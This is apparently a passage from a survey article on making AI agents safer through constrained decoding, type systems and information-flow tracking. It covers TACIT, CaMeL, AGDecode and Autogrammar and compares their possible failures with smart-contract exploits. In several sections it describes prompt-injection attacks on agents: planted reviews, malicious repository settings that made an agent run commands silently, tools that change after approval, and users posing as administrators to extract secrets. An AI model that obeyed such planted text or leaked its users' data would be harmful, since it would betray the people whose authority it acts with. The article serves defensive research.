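*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that masking invalid outputs can also distort the relative probabilities of the valid ones. The researchers asked the model Mixtral for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1. Without constraints, it complied about 90% of the time. They then applied a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the 16 five-digit strings beginning with 1. Half of those 16 strings end in 1, but the model now produced a string ending in 1 only 30% of the time.

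The trouble came from the first digit, where the model gave 0 and 1 roughly equal probabilities and the parser permitted both because each could begin a valid string. But once the model had written a 0, the grammar required four more 0s, even though the model gave 00000 as a whole a very low probability.

Özgü and colleagues simplify the example by assuming a model that chooses every digit with equal probability, so that all 32 five-digit strings are equally likely:

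| String | No grammar | Ideal result with the grammar | Result of masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
| Each of the 16 strings beginning with 1 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/32 |
| Each of the other 15 strings | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |

Masking makes 00000 sixteen times as likely as any other valid string, although the model had no preference for it.

To get the ideal result, the software would have to multiply each token's probability by c, the probability that the model would produce a valid output if it continued from that token without constraints. In the simplified example, c is 1/16 for a first digit of 0, because the model would have to choose four more zeros by chance. For a first digit of 1, c is 1, because any continuation is valid. Multiplying and rescaling gives probabilities of 1/17 for 0 and 16/17 for 1. Masking in effect rounds c up to 1 whenever it is above zero.

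Calculating c exactly is impractical for a real model because c depends on every possible continuation. Park and colleagues proposed an algorithm called ASAp, which starts with ordinary masking and generates outputs repeatedly. After each output, it uses the probabilities of the tokens it blocked to improve its estimates of c. The results provably approach the ideal ones, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that ASAp can need thousands of outputs before it starts to converge.

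More recent methods try to do this work in advance. Özgü and colleagues' SHIM collects 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar and records which are valid. It then trains a small model to estimate c from the parser's current state and the next token. On grammars for database queries and binary arithmetic, SHIM's probabilities were four to five times closer to the ideal than ordinary masking's, by a standard measure. SHIM took at most 25% longer than masking, whereas ASAp took up to 20 times as long as masking.

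Dang and colleagues instead build a simpler statistical model that approximates the language model and allows exact calculations about future tokens. Their software generates several candidate outputs in parallel and uses those calculations to favour the more promising ones. With 16 candidates, the share of correct JSON function calls rose from 69.7% to 71.6%. The extra calculations made generation three to ten times slower than with no constraint.

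Tuccio and colleagues change the language model itself. They train it on outputs that follow the grammar, and reward it based on the probability the original model assigns to the output and how well the original model could reconstruct the input from it. The second reward discourages vague outputs that would be likely for almost any input. Across three tasks and three model sizes, the method improved scores by an average of 9.8 points over ordinary masking and required no extra computation when the model was in use. However, developers have to repeat the training if they change the grammar.

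Even an exact correction would not solve the duplicate invoice problem. If the model would have completed any of the three commands correctly, c is 1 for each, so the ideal probabilities are the same as the masked ones and `PAY` is still twice as likely as `ASK`. These methods preserve the relative probabilities of valid commands, but the model's most likely output was a sentence that the grammar does not allow.

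Diffusion language models fill in several positions at once instead of writing from left to right, so checking each position separately is not enough. Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, give the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a full stop can appear in either position, but a model that fills both positions independently may write "..". Their method chooses among whole sequences that satisfy the constraint. On a test of function calls, it raised one model's accuracy from 63.9% to 71.5% and added less than 5% to the running time.

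### Checkers that reject valid programs

Developers have also extended masking from grammar to type rules, so that a model cannot write code that would fail a type check. These checkers have to judge incomplete programs, and they often do not support the whole language. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested six models with and without a type checker for TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript. In almost every setting, the models solved more problems without the checker. On one benchmark, the strongest model solved 82.3% of the problems without it and 72.3% with it.

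One cause was that the checker, unlike TypeScript, did not allow a program to call a function defined further down. In one problem, a model began to call `isPalindrome`, a function it would normally have defined later. The checker blocked the name after "is", so the model wrote `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether something is not a number. The program passed the type check but gave the wrong answer. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time. The checker would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 successfully compiled programs that a small model had written without it.

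Biagiola and colleagues then tried to train two models to write programs the checker would accept, rewarding them for each one it did. After training, the larger model solved about five percentage points more of that benchmark's problems with the checker on than it had before, though it still did better with the checker off. The smaller model became worse at solving problems without the checker, which the researchers attribute to rewarding accepted programs whether or not they worked.

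They also tested TOML, a simple format for configuration files, with a checker that supported the whole format. Here constrained decoding improved results, by 2.5% for a large model and by up to 54% for a small one. When the researchers removed features from the checker, performance fell by as much as 97%. Programmers can learn what a restricted language such as Clarity leaves out, but a model trained on the full language still gives high probabilities to code that the checker will block.

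### AGDecode: judging what a half-written program means

Type rules prevent only some programming errors. In C, a program that requests memory may receive a null pointer, an address it must not use, if no memory is available. The program may crash if it writes to that address without checking it first, or if it divides by a number that turns out to be zero. *AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) presents a system designed to block such mistakes while a model is still writing the code. The system can enforce any rule that a developer can express in a suitable logical form.

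AGDecode checks each proposed token in four steps:

1. It arranges the program so far as a tree, with a hole wherever the model has not yet written something.
2. It attaches facts to the parts of the tree, such as the type of an expression or whether a pointer could be null. Rules written by the developer determine how each fact follows from others.
3. It translates the tree and the rules into logical formulas. A hole becomes a choice among everything the grammar allows there.
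4. It asks a solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas, whether any way of filling the holes would give a program that obeys the rules. If there is none, AGDecode rejects the token.

Maghera and colleagues explain this with a tiny language that has whole numbers, decimals and text. The language can add numbers but not pieces of text. If the first line of a program declares a text variable called `foo`, AGDecode would judge these beginnings as follows:

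| Text so far | Can it still become valid? |
|---|---|
| `str foo =` | Yes, if a piece of text follows |
| `str foo = "bar"` | Yes, the line is already complete |
| `str foo = "bar" +` | No, because no sum in this language produces text |
| `str foo = 5` | No, because neither a number nor a sum can be text |

An ordinary grammar would accept all four, because each has a valid form.

The researchers proved that AGDecode is sound and complete relative to an ideal solver. This means that if the solver always gave the right answer, AGDecode would block every token that makes a valid program impossible and no others. They checked the central proofs in Rocq (formerly Coq). As with Dexter, the proof takes the rules as given. Maghera and colleagues acknowledge that writing these rules by hand is complex and "highly susceptible to human error".

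Real solvers sometimes fail to reach an answer in a reasonable time. In conservative mode, AGDecode then rejects the token, which is safe but may block a valid program. In speculative mode, it accepts the token and continues. Each later check covers the whole program up to that point, so a successful check also confirms the tokens accepted earlier without an answer.

The researchers tested speculative mode with CodeLlama-13B, an older code-writing model, on 77 programming problems, limiting each check to 5 seconds. The rules covered three faults: using a null pointer, dividing by zero, and reading a variable before giving it a value. In one example, a function confirmed that a pointer called `arr` was not null before reading from it. When the researchers deleted the confirmation, AGDecode rejected the bracket that would have begun the read. They illustrate its effect with examples like this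 one but give no success rate for the 77 problems.

Maghera and colleagues report that 2,757 of 11,804 checks, or about 23%, reached the time limit without an answer. Half of all rejections took about two thousandths of a second or less, while a typical acceptance took between one and two seconds. The length of the program mattered less than what the model was in the middle of writing. For example, if the model had just typed `i` inside the brackets of a list, the solver had to consider every expression that could begin with that letter. Once the statement was complete, the same check became simple. They conclude that checking after each token is mostly impractical but that checking after each statement can work.

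Sometimes the model also reached a dead end, because AGDecode could not go back and delete tokens already written. In C, `*arr` reads the value at the address in `arr`. If AGDecode rejected `arr` because the program had not checked it for null, the model had to put some other pointer after the asterisk, which almost always ruined the program. For the same reason, AGDecode could not recover when a late check failed after several unverified tokens, any of which might have caused the failure.

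When a check times out, conservative mode stops, as Sui's validators have done since HamsterWheel. Speculative mode is reasonable for a draft, because unfinished code does nothing. But if the final check also times out, the program is still unverified, and a harness that ran it would lose the protection. Even a program that passed might misuse memory in other ways, because the rules in this test did not model memory fully.

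TACIT, the subject of the next section, avoids judging half-written programs by checking the types of each complete program before it runs.

### Temporal-logic rules for a whole run

All of these methods check one output at a time, so they would not stop the payments assistant from making forty valid payments in an afternoon. To prevent that, the harness needs rules about the order and number of an agent's actions.

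In *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees*, Cheang, Hulette and colleagues (2026) write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. "G" means that something holds at every step from now on, "F" that it holds at some later step, and "X" that it holds at the next step.

They applied the rules to Autogrammar, an agent that writes grammars for constrained decoding. Many services accept commands in small languages of their own, often without a published grammar. The researchers, most of whom work at Amazon Web Services, counted at least 59 such languages across the company's services. Autogrammar learns a grammar from documentation and from records of valid and invalid commands. At each step, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as proposing a grammar, testing one,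 or returning the final result. The rules then limit its choices:

- After testing a grammar, the agent may not test it again until the set of examples has changed.
- It may generate new test examples for each grammar only once.
- When its time is up, its next action must be to return a grammar.

In symbols, the second rule is G (generate(g) → X G not generate(g)). This means that at every step, if the agent generates examples for grammar g, it never does so again from the next step onwards. If the model proposes an action that would break a rule, the harness rejects it and prompts the model for another.

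Adding the efficiency rules made Autogrammar 3.8 times faster, with no statistically significant loss in the precision of its grammars. In a separate test, constrained decoding with the learned grammars improved another model's results on eight of ten real tasks. Autogrammar needed the records of past commands, because for one of the three languages tested, grammars learned from documentation alone were far less precise.

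The researchers also guarantee that the agent never trains on its test data, by giving it no action that can read that data for training. This guarantee does not depend on temporal logic.

A rule of the same form could stop the payments assistant from paying an invoice twice, provided each `PAY` command included the invoice number. The harness would keep a list of paid invoices and reject any repeat. But if a supplier sent the same bill under a new number, the harness would treat it as a new invoice.

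Rejecting actions can enforce a rule that something must never happen, because a particular action would break it. But it cannot by itself enforce a rule that the assistant must eventually answer every supplier, because the assistant can keep postponing an answer without breaking the rule at any step. Autogrammar avoids this difficulty by setting a deadline, after which the only action the harness accepts is returning a grammar.

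## TACIT: making an agent write programs in a capability-safe language

An agent that uses TACIT acts by writing programs in Scala. Martin Odersky, who designed Scala, built TACIT with four colleagues at EPFL in Lausanne. TACIT stands for "Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types".

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weakness of ordinary permission systems. An agent may be allowed to read a private file and to send messages. Each action is acceptable alone, but together they can leak the file. To prevent this, the harness has to control where information goes, as well as which tools the agent uses.

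Most agents call tools one at a time. An agent that uses TACIT works like this instead:

1. The agent submits a short Scala program.
2. The compiler checks the whole program. If it finds an error, nothing runs, and the agent gets the error message and can try again.
3. If the program passes, TACIT runs it and returns the output to the agent.

The program can access files, the network and other software only through TACIT's library, which is about 1,000 lines long. TACIT connects to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving agents tools, so existing agents such as Claude Code can use it without modification.

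### Types that list capabilities

Capabilities in Scala are ordinary objects, such as file handles, and programs cannot forge them, just as on Sui. With a feature called capture checking, Scala's compiler can also record in a function's type which capabilities the function uses, even those it takes from the surrounding code instead of receiving as arguments.

For example, a program might have access to a file `f` and define a function that writes text to it. The function's only argument is the text, but its type also mentions `f`:

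| Type | What the function may use |
|---|---|
| `String -> Unit` | No capabilities |
| `String ->{f} Unit` | The file `f` |
| `String => Unit` | Any capability |

`String` means the function takes text, and `Unit` means it returns no useful value. The compiler works out which capabilities each function uses. It accepts a function that uses fewer capabilities than the surrounding code permits and rejects one that uses more.

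A function with no capabilities is pure, meaning it has no side effects. It can calculate a result, but it cannot write to a file, send a message or print anything. Only the parts of a program that handle secrets have to be pure.

*What's in the Box* (2025), a paper on capture checking, reports that the extra check took less than 15% of the time needed to compile Scala's standard library.

### The wrapper for classified data

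Whoever sets up TACIT marks certain folders as classified. When a program reads a file from one of them, it receives the text in a wrapper of type `Classified[String]`. To work with the text, the program passes a function to the wrapper's `map` method, which applies it to the hidden text and wraps the result. `map` accepts only pure functions.

Suppose a user wants a summary of a confidential contract. The agent's model runs in the cloud, and the user doesn't want its provider to see the contract. TACIT can therefore connect to a second model, which runs locally and which the user trusts. The compiler would accept this program, adapted from one of the paper's examples:

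```scala
val summary = requestFileSystem("/data") {
  val contract = readClassified("/data/secret/contract.txt")
  chat(contract.map(text => "Summarise this: " + text))
}
println(summary)
```

The function inside `map` only joins two pieces of text, so it is pure. The `chat` function sends the wrapped text to the local model and returns a wrapped answer. TACIT has two output channels, and the last line prints to both. The user's terminal shows the summary, while the agent receives only `Classified(****)`. If the user asks how long the summary is, the agent can write a program that calculates the length, but only the user will see the number.

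The compiler would reject this program:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/data") {
  val contract = readClassified("/data/secret/contract.txt")
  contract.map(text => println(text))
}
```

Inside `map`, the text is no longer wrapped, so printing it would show the contract to the agent. But printing requires a capability, `io`, which the compiler includes in the function's type. A function that prints the text has type `String ->{io} Unit`, while `map` requires `String -> Unit`. The compiler reports the mismatch before the program opens the file, whether the agent made a mistake, followed an attacker's instructions or meant to leak the contract.

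### Permissions that end with a block

Both programs call `requestFileSystem`, which grants access to one folder for the code between the braces. The compiler checks that nothing leaving the block still holds this permission. For example, it would reject a program that returned an open file handle or a function that would read a file later. The accepted program returns only the wrapped summary, which gives no access to the folder.

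Permissions for network hosts and external commands work the same way. An agent that needs the same folder in its next program has to request it again, whereas an `AdminCap` on Sui can stay in an account indefinitely.

The compiler cannot check everything in advance. A program may compute a file's path while it runs, so the library checks at that point that the path is inside the permitted folder.

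### The trusted base

Odersky and colleagues trust the Scala compiler, TACIT's library, the runtime and the local model. They treat the cloud model, every program it submits and any outside text it reads as possibly malicious.

The compiler checks the agent's programs in "safe mode", which forbids language features that could hide a capability from the type checker. Library code sometimes needs those features, so its author can mark a module as safe, and the compiler accepts the label without checking it. The types also cannot guarantee that the local model retains nothing from one request when it answers the next, so whoever installs the model has to ensure that.

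The basic type system behind capture checking has machine-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet proved that safe mode provides the protection they intend. Capture checking is still an experimental feature of Scala.

### The leak tests

The researchers gave an agent a software project with a folder of secrets, including passwords and confidential documents. They wrote 12 ordinary tasks and combined each with 10 prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in text the agent will read. They also wrote 11 malicious tasks, in which the user tries to obtain the secrets. In five, the user asks for the secrets directly, and in six, the user uses a pretext, such as claiming to be an administrator dealing with an emergency.

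That makes 131 trials for each of two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5. Each trial ran once with the secrets wrapped and once with them as plain text. These are the numbers of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output:

| Model and type of trial | Wrapped | Not wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, injections | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, malicious tasks | 11 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
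| MiniMax M2.5, injections | 120 of 120 | 117 of 120 |
| MiniMax M2.5, malicious tasks | 11 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

Without the wrapper, 98.5% of Claude's trials and 91.6% of MiniMax's were secure. With it, neither model leaked anything.

Most of these trials are weak evidence about the wrapper, because the models resisted nearly all the injections without it. Only 13 of the 262 unwrapped trials leaked a secret, and ten of those were malicious tasks. The comparison therefore depends mainly on 11 tasks, only five of them direct requests. If those 11 were a random sample of possible attacks, a perfect score would still be compatible with a leak rate of up to about 24%. The rule about pure functions is a better reason for confidence, because it applies to every program an agent could write. The trials are useful mainly as a check that the software enforces the rule.

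The wrapper did not make the agents less useful. Claude completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks with the wrapper and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without. Odersky and colleagues warn that Claude's lower figure may be an artefact of the test. Without the wrapper, Claude often ran out of time or turns, and it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

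### Customer service and coding

The researchers also tested whether writing Scala makes an agent worse at ordinary work. They used τ²-bench, in which an agent helps simulated customers of an airline and a shop, and ran each task ten times. The table shows the share of tasks solved:

| Model | Airline, tool calls | Airline, Scala | Shop, tool calls | Shop, Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
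| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

All three models did slightly better with Scala. The researchers think the types and the compiler's error messages gave the models clearer information than ordinary tool calls do.

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% with ordinary tools, a difference of five problems. Coding agents usually work by typing shell commands, which are harder to express through TACIT's library.

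In the customer service tests, the agents had to rewrite between 0.32% and 7.93% of their programs, depending on the model and the task. When they did, they needed fewer than 1.4 attempts on average. Many of the errors were unrelated to security. For instance, the models often forgot when writing prices that Scala can use a dollar sign to insert a variable into text.

### One injection on AgentDojo

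AgentDojo is a widely used test of prompt injection. The researchers adapted its four standard sets of tasks, which cover banking, office work, the messaging service Slack and travel. The agent received e-mails, web pages and reviews in wrapped form, so it could process them or show them to the user without reading them itself.

The researchers ran 963 trials on each of two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high, and AgentDojo counted one injection as successful. A user had asked o4-mini-high to book a hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user word for word. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful if particular text appears in the output. The researchers attribute the result to this scoring method, because the reviews were public and the user was allowed to see them.

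*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) supports this explanation. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL, a rival system, also failed once because it quoted hotel reviews. But they point out that each TACIT trial ran only once, and that some systems can score highly on AgentDojo without much enforcement. In 97 of the 144 banking trials, the attack needs an action that the user's task would never involve. A system that plans all its actions before it reads any outside text can defeat most such attacks by design alone. TACIT's agent can write a program, look at the result and then write another, so its score depends entirely on the types. Garby and colleagues also note that TACIT as a whole has no machine-checked proof.

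### Actions that TACIT permits

The compiler checks only whether an agent has permission to take an action. If the payments assistant used TACIT and had permission to pay ACME, it could still pay the same invoice twice. Odersky and colleagues say the system isn't meant to prevent wrong answers or mistaken decisions. They suggest limiting how often an agent may use a permission, but leave this for future work.

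TACIT also does not cover timing channels, in which someone can learn about a secret from how long a program takes. External commands are a larger practical gap. Scala's rules do not apply to other programs the agent starts, so the protection depends on which commands are permitted. The researchers recommend short lists of specific commands, combined with a sandbox that isolates the whole process from the rest of the computer.

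### CaMeL: tracking data while a program runs

TACIT tracks what code can do, whereas CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, tracks where data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed CaMeL after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". Willison had earlier proposed the idea behind it, dividing an agent's work between two models.

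As TechSpot explains, a "privileged" model plans the actions but never sees e-mails or documents. A "quarantined" model reads them but has no access to tools. If the payments assistant used CaMeL and its owner asked it to pay the invoice in the latest e-mail, it would work like this:

1. The privileged model reads the owner's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the e-mail, has the quarantined model extract the payee and the amount, and then makes the payment.
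2. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source. The payee and the amount both get labels showing that they came from an e-mail.
3. Before the payment, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. If the policy does not allow a payee from an e-mail, it blocks the payment or asks the owner to confirm it.

An attacker who controls the e-mail cannot add a new action, because the program was complete before any model read the e-mail. The attacker could still change the payee, so CaMeL also needs the policy check.

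According to Odersky and colleagues, CaMeL's programs cannot define their own functions, because functions would make it much harder to follow data through a program. TACIT's agents write in Scala, where each function's type lists its capabilities, so the compiler can check functions one at a time and agents can write almost any kind of program. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a response from a security company, Tallam and Miller (2025) had recommended moving CaMeL's labels into a type system, because Python programs are hard to analyse before they run. They also wanted bounded loops. TACIT has a type system but, unlike Clarity, allows recursion and unbounded loops.

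CaMeL's policies can reduce the number of tasks it completes. Garby and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks without attacks, using two newer models. It completed 32 of 48 runs with one model and 34 with the other when the policies were off, but 18 with each when they were on. The researchers' own agent, Randori, completed 36 with its checks on, using one of the same models.

Randori runs in a small language, LLMbda, for which Garby and colleagues have machine-checked proofs about how information can flow. Programs in LLMbda may explicitly approve untrusted data for a sensitive action, and the proofs do not cover whether that approval is wise. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both on a task in which the user tells the agent to make whatever payment a file specifies. If the agent could not approve untrusted data, it would resist these attacks but could not do the task.

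*CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes adding temporal logic to CaMeL, identifies another limitation. CaMeL checks individual actions and data flows but has no general way to state a rule about a whole run, such as that something must eventually happen.

CaMeL's designers also considered only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that its guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if CaMeL protects each one. The agents need to tell each other which parts of a message are trusted instructions and which are outside data, so the researchers designed a protocol that keeps the two separate. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with the new protocol. The agents completed fewer tasks with the protocol, though the drop was modest for the strongest models. TACIT's designers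 expect that an agent could pass a limited set of its capabilities to a helper, but they have not fully tested this.

### LACUNA and the cost of typed programs

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later and more ambitious system from the TACIT group, lets a programmer leave gaps in a Scala program for a model to fill while the program is running. The programmer describes the task and states the type of result the gap needs. The compiler then checks the model's code, including its use of capabilities, as if the programmer had written it there. The model's code can contain further gaps.

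The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one example, a model's code subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program needs a number. The compiler rejects the code, so the balance stays at 100. In a language that catches such errors only at run time, the balance would already have dropped to 50.

LACUNA let more attacks through than TACIT did. Attacks succeeded in eight of 1,898 AgentDojo trials, seven of them with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhao and colleagues explain that a well-typed program can still be incorrect, and that types cannot stop an attacker who persuades the model to misuse a permission its task requires.

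The next table compares the share of AgentDojo tasks that o4-mini-high completed with each system:

| Tasks | CaMeL | TACIT | LACUNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 62.5% | 59.0% | 66.0% |
| Office work | 81.4% | 52.9% | 55.5% |
| Slack | 68.6% | 47.6% | 49.5% |
| Travel | 74.3% | 68.6% | 71.4% |

Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's scores as comparable to CaMeL's. That description is reasonable for banking and travel, but with this model TACIT was more than 28 percentage points behind on office work and 21 behind on Slack. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two systems were within nine points of each other on banking, office work and Slack.

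LACUNA also did worse than ordinary tool calls on a larger set of 392 customer service tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with tool calls. The paper calls this "on par", but 14 points is a substantial gap, and the gap on the shop tasks was 22 points. A weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, solved 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% with tool calls. TACIT's small gains on τ²-bench therefore do not show that agents can generally write typed programs without solving fewer tasks.

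The compiler also rejected far more code than in TACIT's tests, including 22.4% of DeepSeek's attempts on the shop tasks and 89% of Gemini's on tasks for a telephone company. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is because models have seen less Scala than Python in training. Rejected code can do no harm, but an agent makes no progress until it writes code the compiler accepts.

### AeonBox and an agent without a shell

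AeonBox, a prototype by Alcides Fonseca, uses types to control the order of an agent's actions. Fonseca's paper *AeonBox* gives the example of an agent with access to GitHub, where programmers store code in public and private repositories. The agent may read a private repository or post a public message, but it should not post a public message after reading a private repository.

Each action in AeonBox needs a session object, whose type records whether the agent has read anything private. The action uses up the session and returns a new one, so the agent cannot reuse an earlier session, much as a Move program cannot spend a coin twice. Reading a private repository returns a session marked as tainted. Posting publicly requires an untainted one, so a checker rejects any program that tries to post after reading a private repository.

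AeonBox uses liquid types, which add logical conditions to ordinary types. For instance, a liquid type can require a number to be nonzero, and a solver checks the condition before the program runs. This makes AeonBox more precise than a list of permissions, but someone has to describe every relevant action correctly. Fonseca therefore limits the guarantee to "the boundaries we modeled" and gives a worked example but no test results.

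Another prototype, a coding agent, has no shell. It can read and edit files, but to run anything it must write a program in Rust and compile it to WebAssembly, a low-level format that runs in isolation. The compiled program has no network access and can open only the folders that the agent names when it starts the program. The harness records those names, so a reviewer can see which files the program could have changed.

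By default, each program must stop after 20 billion instructions, much like a contract that runs out of gas. The agent can use third-party libraries by downloading their source code, but this works well only for small libraries with no dependencies.

The WebAssembly agent limits which files a program can reach, but not what the program does with their contents. Odersky and colleagues make this point about sandboxes in general.

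## Which failures carry over to AI agents

Agent systems such as TACIT and CaMeL use many of the same protections as contract languages, including capabilities, type checks and restricted syntax, so they could fail in some of the same ways. No published study appears to compare the two fields case by case, and the pairings in the table below are inferences. The last column describes the evidence for each problem in agents only. "Seen in practice" means someone has caused the problem in a working agent, "shown in a study" means researchers have observed it in tests, and "argued" means someone has only pointed out the possibility.

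| Case | What failed | What the language still guaranteed | Counterpart in an agent harness | Evidence for the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cetus | An overflow check in a shared library | Nobody copied, lost or forged a token | A bug in the library that carries out the agent's actions | Argued |
| Pawtato | A function that issued permissions | Nobody forged a permission | A harness that accepts weak proof of authority | Seen in practice, though the match is loose |
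| Move's verifier | The verifier | The rules held in all the code that the verifier analysed | A checker that accepts a forbidden action or never finishes | Shown in studies, without an attack |
| Flow | The runtime | Every contract's source code obeyed the type rules | Parts of a harness that disagree about what a value is | Shown in a study |
| Vyper | The compiler | The lock still stopped repeated calls to one function | A harness that turns a valid command into the wrong action | Argued |
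| ALEX | The exchange's handling of outside code | Every call finished, and none re-entered the exchange | An agent that reads an attacker's text or uses an attacker's tool | Seen in practice and shown in studies |
| Dexter | The specification | The program did what its specification required | Rules that leave out something the user cares about | Shown in studies |

### The seven pairings

The closest equivalent to Cetus's faulty check is a bug in the library an agent uses to act. TACIT depends on such a library, and each new kind of work also needs wrapper code, which came to a few hundred lines for each of the customer service tests. The compiler accepts some of the library's code without checking it, though Odersky and colleagues report no bug of this kind. A small library is easier to review than a large one, but it could still contain such a bug, since the function that failed at Cetus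 was also short.

Pawtato's code accepted an object as proof of authority even though anyone could get one. A harness can make a similar mistake by treating a file as evidence of what the user wants. Odersky and colleagues mention that the security firm Check Point got an agent to run commands silently by putting malicious settings in a code repository. Such settings are poor evidence of the user's wishes because an outsider may be able to write them. The comparison is loose, since Odersky and colleagues cite the attack as an example of prompt injection, not of a wrongly granted permission.

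The evidence for faulty verifiers consists of ordinary malfunctions. Some grammar engines crash or produce incorrect output, and many of AGDecode's checks ran out of time. The risk depends partly on the size of the language being checked. A checker for the payments assistant's three commands could be very short, while one for whole programs, such as Scala's safe mode, is closer to Move's verifier.

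In the Flow attack, one part of the runtime treated a value as data while another treated it as an asset. An agent harness similarly has to distinguish trusted instructions from outside data. Odersky and colleagues point out that systems like CaMeL, which label data while a program runs, lose the labels once a value enters a model's conversation as ordinary text. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured a related problem in messages between agents, where about one attack in 500 got past CaMeL, which may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

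A failure like Vyper's can occur wherever a harness translates an agent's output. If the payments assistant writes `PAY ACME 50`, some code has to turn that line into a request to a bank, and a mistake in that code would undo the protection of a correct grammar. Odersky and colleagues list the Scala compiler among the components they trust, but they report no failure like Vyper's. Agents have one advantage here, because repairing a harness protects every later action, while contract developers often cannot make repairs. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 541 past attacks on Ethereum and similar blockchains, of which only 153 involved a contract that its developers could upgrade.

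The ALEX pairing has the best evidence. Agents act with their users' authority while constantly reading text and using tools that other people wrote. Odersky and colleagues cite the researcher Johann Rehberger, who extracted user data through Anthropic's own file storage service. They also cite a security audit of the Model Context Protocol that demonstrated "rug pulls", in which a tool changes after the user has approved it. ALEX's attacker likewise got approval for one piece of code and ran another. Contracts on Stacks can now check the hash of another contract's code before calling it. This check is harder for a tool that runs on somebody else's server, because the operator can change the code without telling anyone.

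Dexter's specification allowed a sale that no depositor would have accepted. Agents' rules may be worse, because software often has to translate them from ordinary language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that such translations usually have the correct form but often the wrong meaning. If the meaning is wrong, a verifier would prove that the agent obeys a rule nobody intended.

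### Programs that nobody reviews in advance

A contract's code usually doesn't change between its release and its first use, so an auditor can spend weeks on it. An agent may write a new program every minute and run it immediately, so only automatic checks are fast enough. The Scala compiler usually checks one of TACIT's programs in under a second. Asking the user to approve each action is a poor substitute because, as Odersky and colleagues note, people tire of the requests and tend to ignore them.

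The harness changes much less often, so developers can audit it the way they audit a contract. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, suggests treating the model as an "untrusted proposer" and making the part that carries out actions predictable and verified. Blockchain nodes also treat contract authors as untrusted.

Verifying a whole plan in advance is harder. *SoK* lists three obstacles: long tasks have too many possible states, models do not always give the same output, and an agent sees only part of its surroundings. An agent that chooses among three actions at each of 20 steps has about 3.5 billion possible sequences, even before counting how the rest of the world might respond. A tool can avoid trying them all by proving that no step can break a rule, just as developers prove that no call can make a contract insolvent. But this works only for rules that a tool can check one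 step at a time.

Untrusted text, such as an attacker's e-mail, may change the program an agent writes. A Clarity contract does not have this problem, because the data it receives cannot rewrite it. TACIT does not try to prevent the text from influencing the agent, but it checks the new program against the same permissions as any other. The attacker can therefore still get the agent to do anything its permissions allow.

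### Rules for tasks without a balance

Token ownership follows a few simple rules. For example, a transfer should leave the total number of tokens unchanged, and a testing tool needed only that rule to find the flaw in iToken. Few of the tasks people give to agents have comparable rules. When an agent answers a complaint or summarises a contract, two reasonable people may disagree about whether the result is good.

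Designers can still write down some things that an agent must not do. *SoK* gives the examples of deleting files outside a permitted folder and sending an external e-mail without approval. A harness can prevent both, but an agent that avoids them may still do the job badly.

The harness's intervention may even leave things in a worse state. For example, an agent might cancel a customer's flight and then be blocked from booking the replacement. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study on τ-bench, a customer service test, in which a system blocked most of the individually unsafe actions but did not reliably produce safe completed tasks. The survey calls this the "verifier tax" and says that two later benchmarks show a similar pattern.

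The survey names five things that a verification method for agents should achieve:

- It accepts no unsafe plan.
- It rejects no safe one.
- It copes with large tasks.
- Its formal terms correspond to the right things in the world.
- The agent remains useful.

No existing method achieves all five. Monitoring an agent while it runs is the most mature approach and the only one the survey found in production use, but its guarantees cover only one or a few steps.

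### Freezing, halting and undoing

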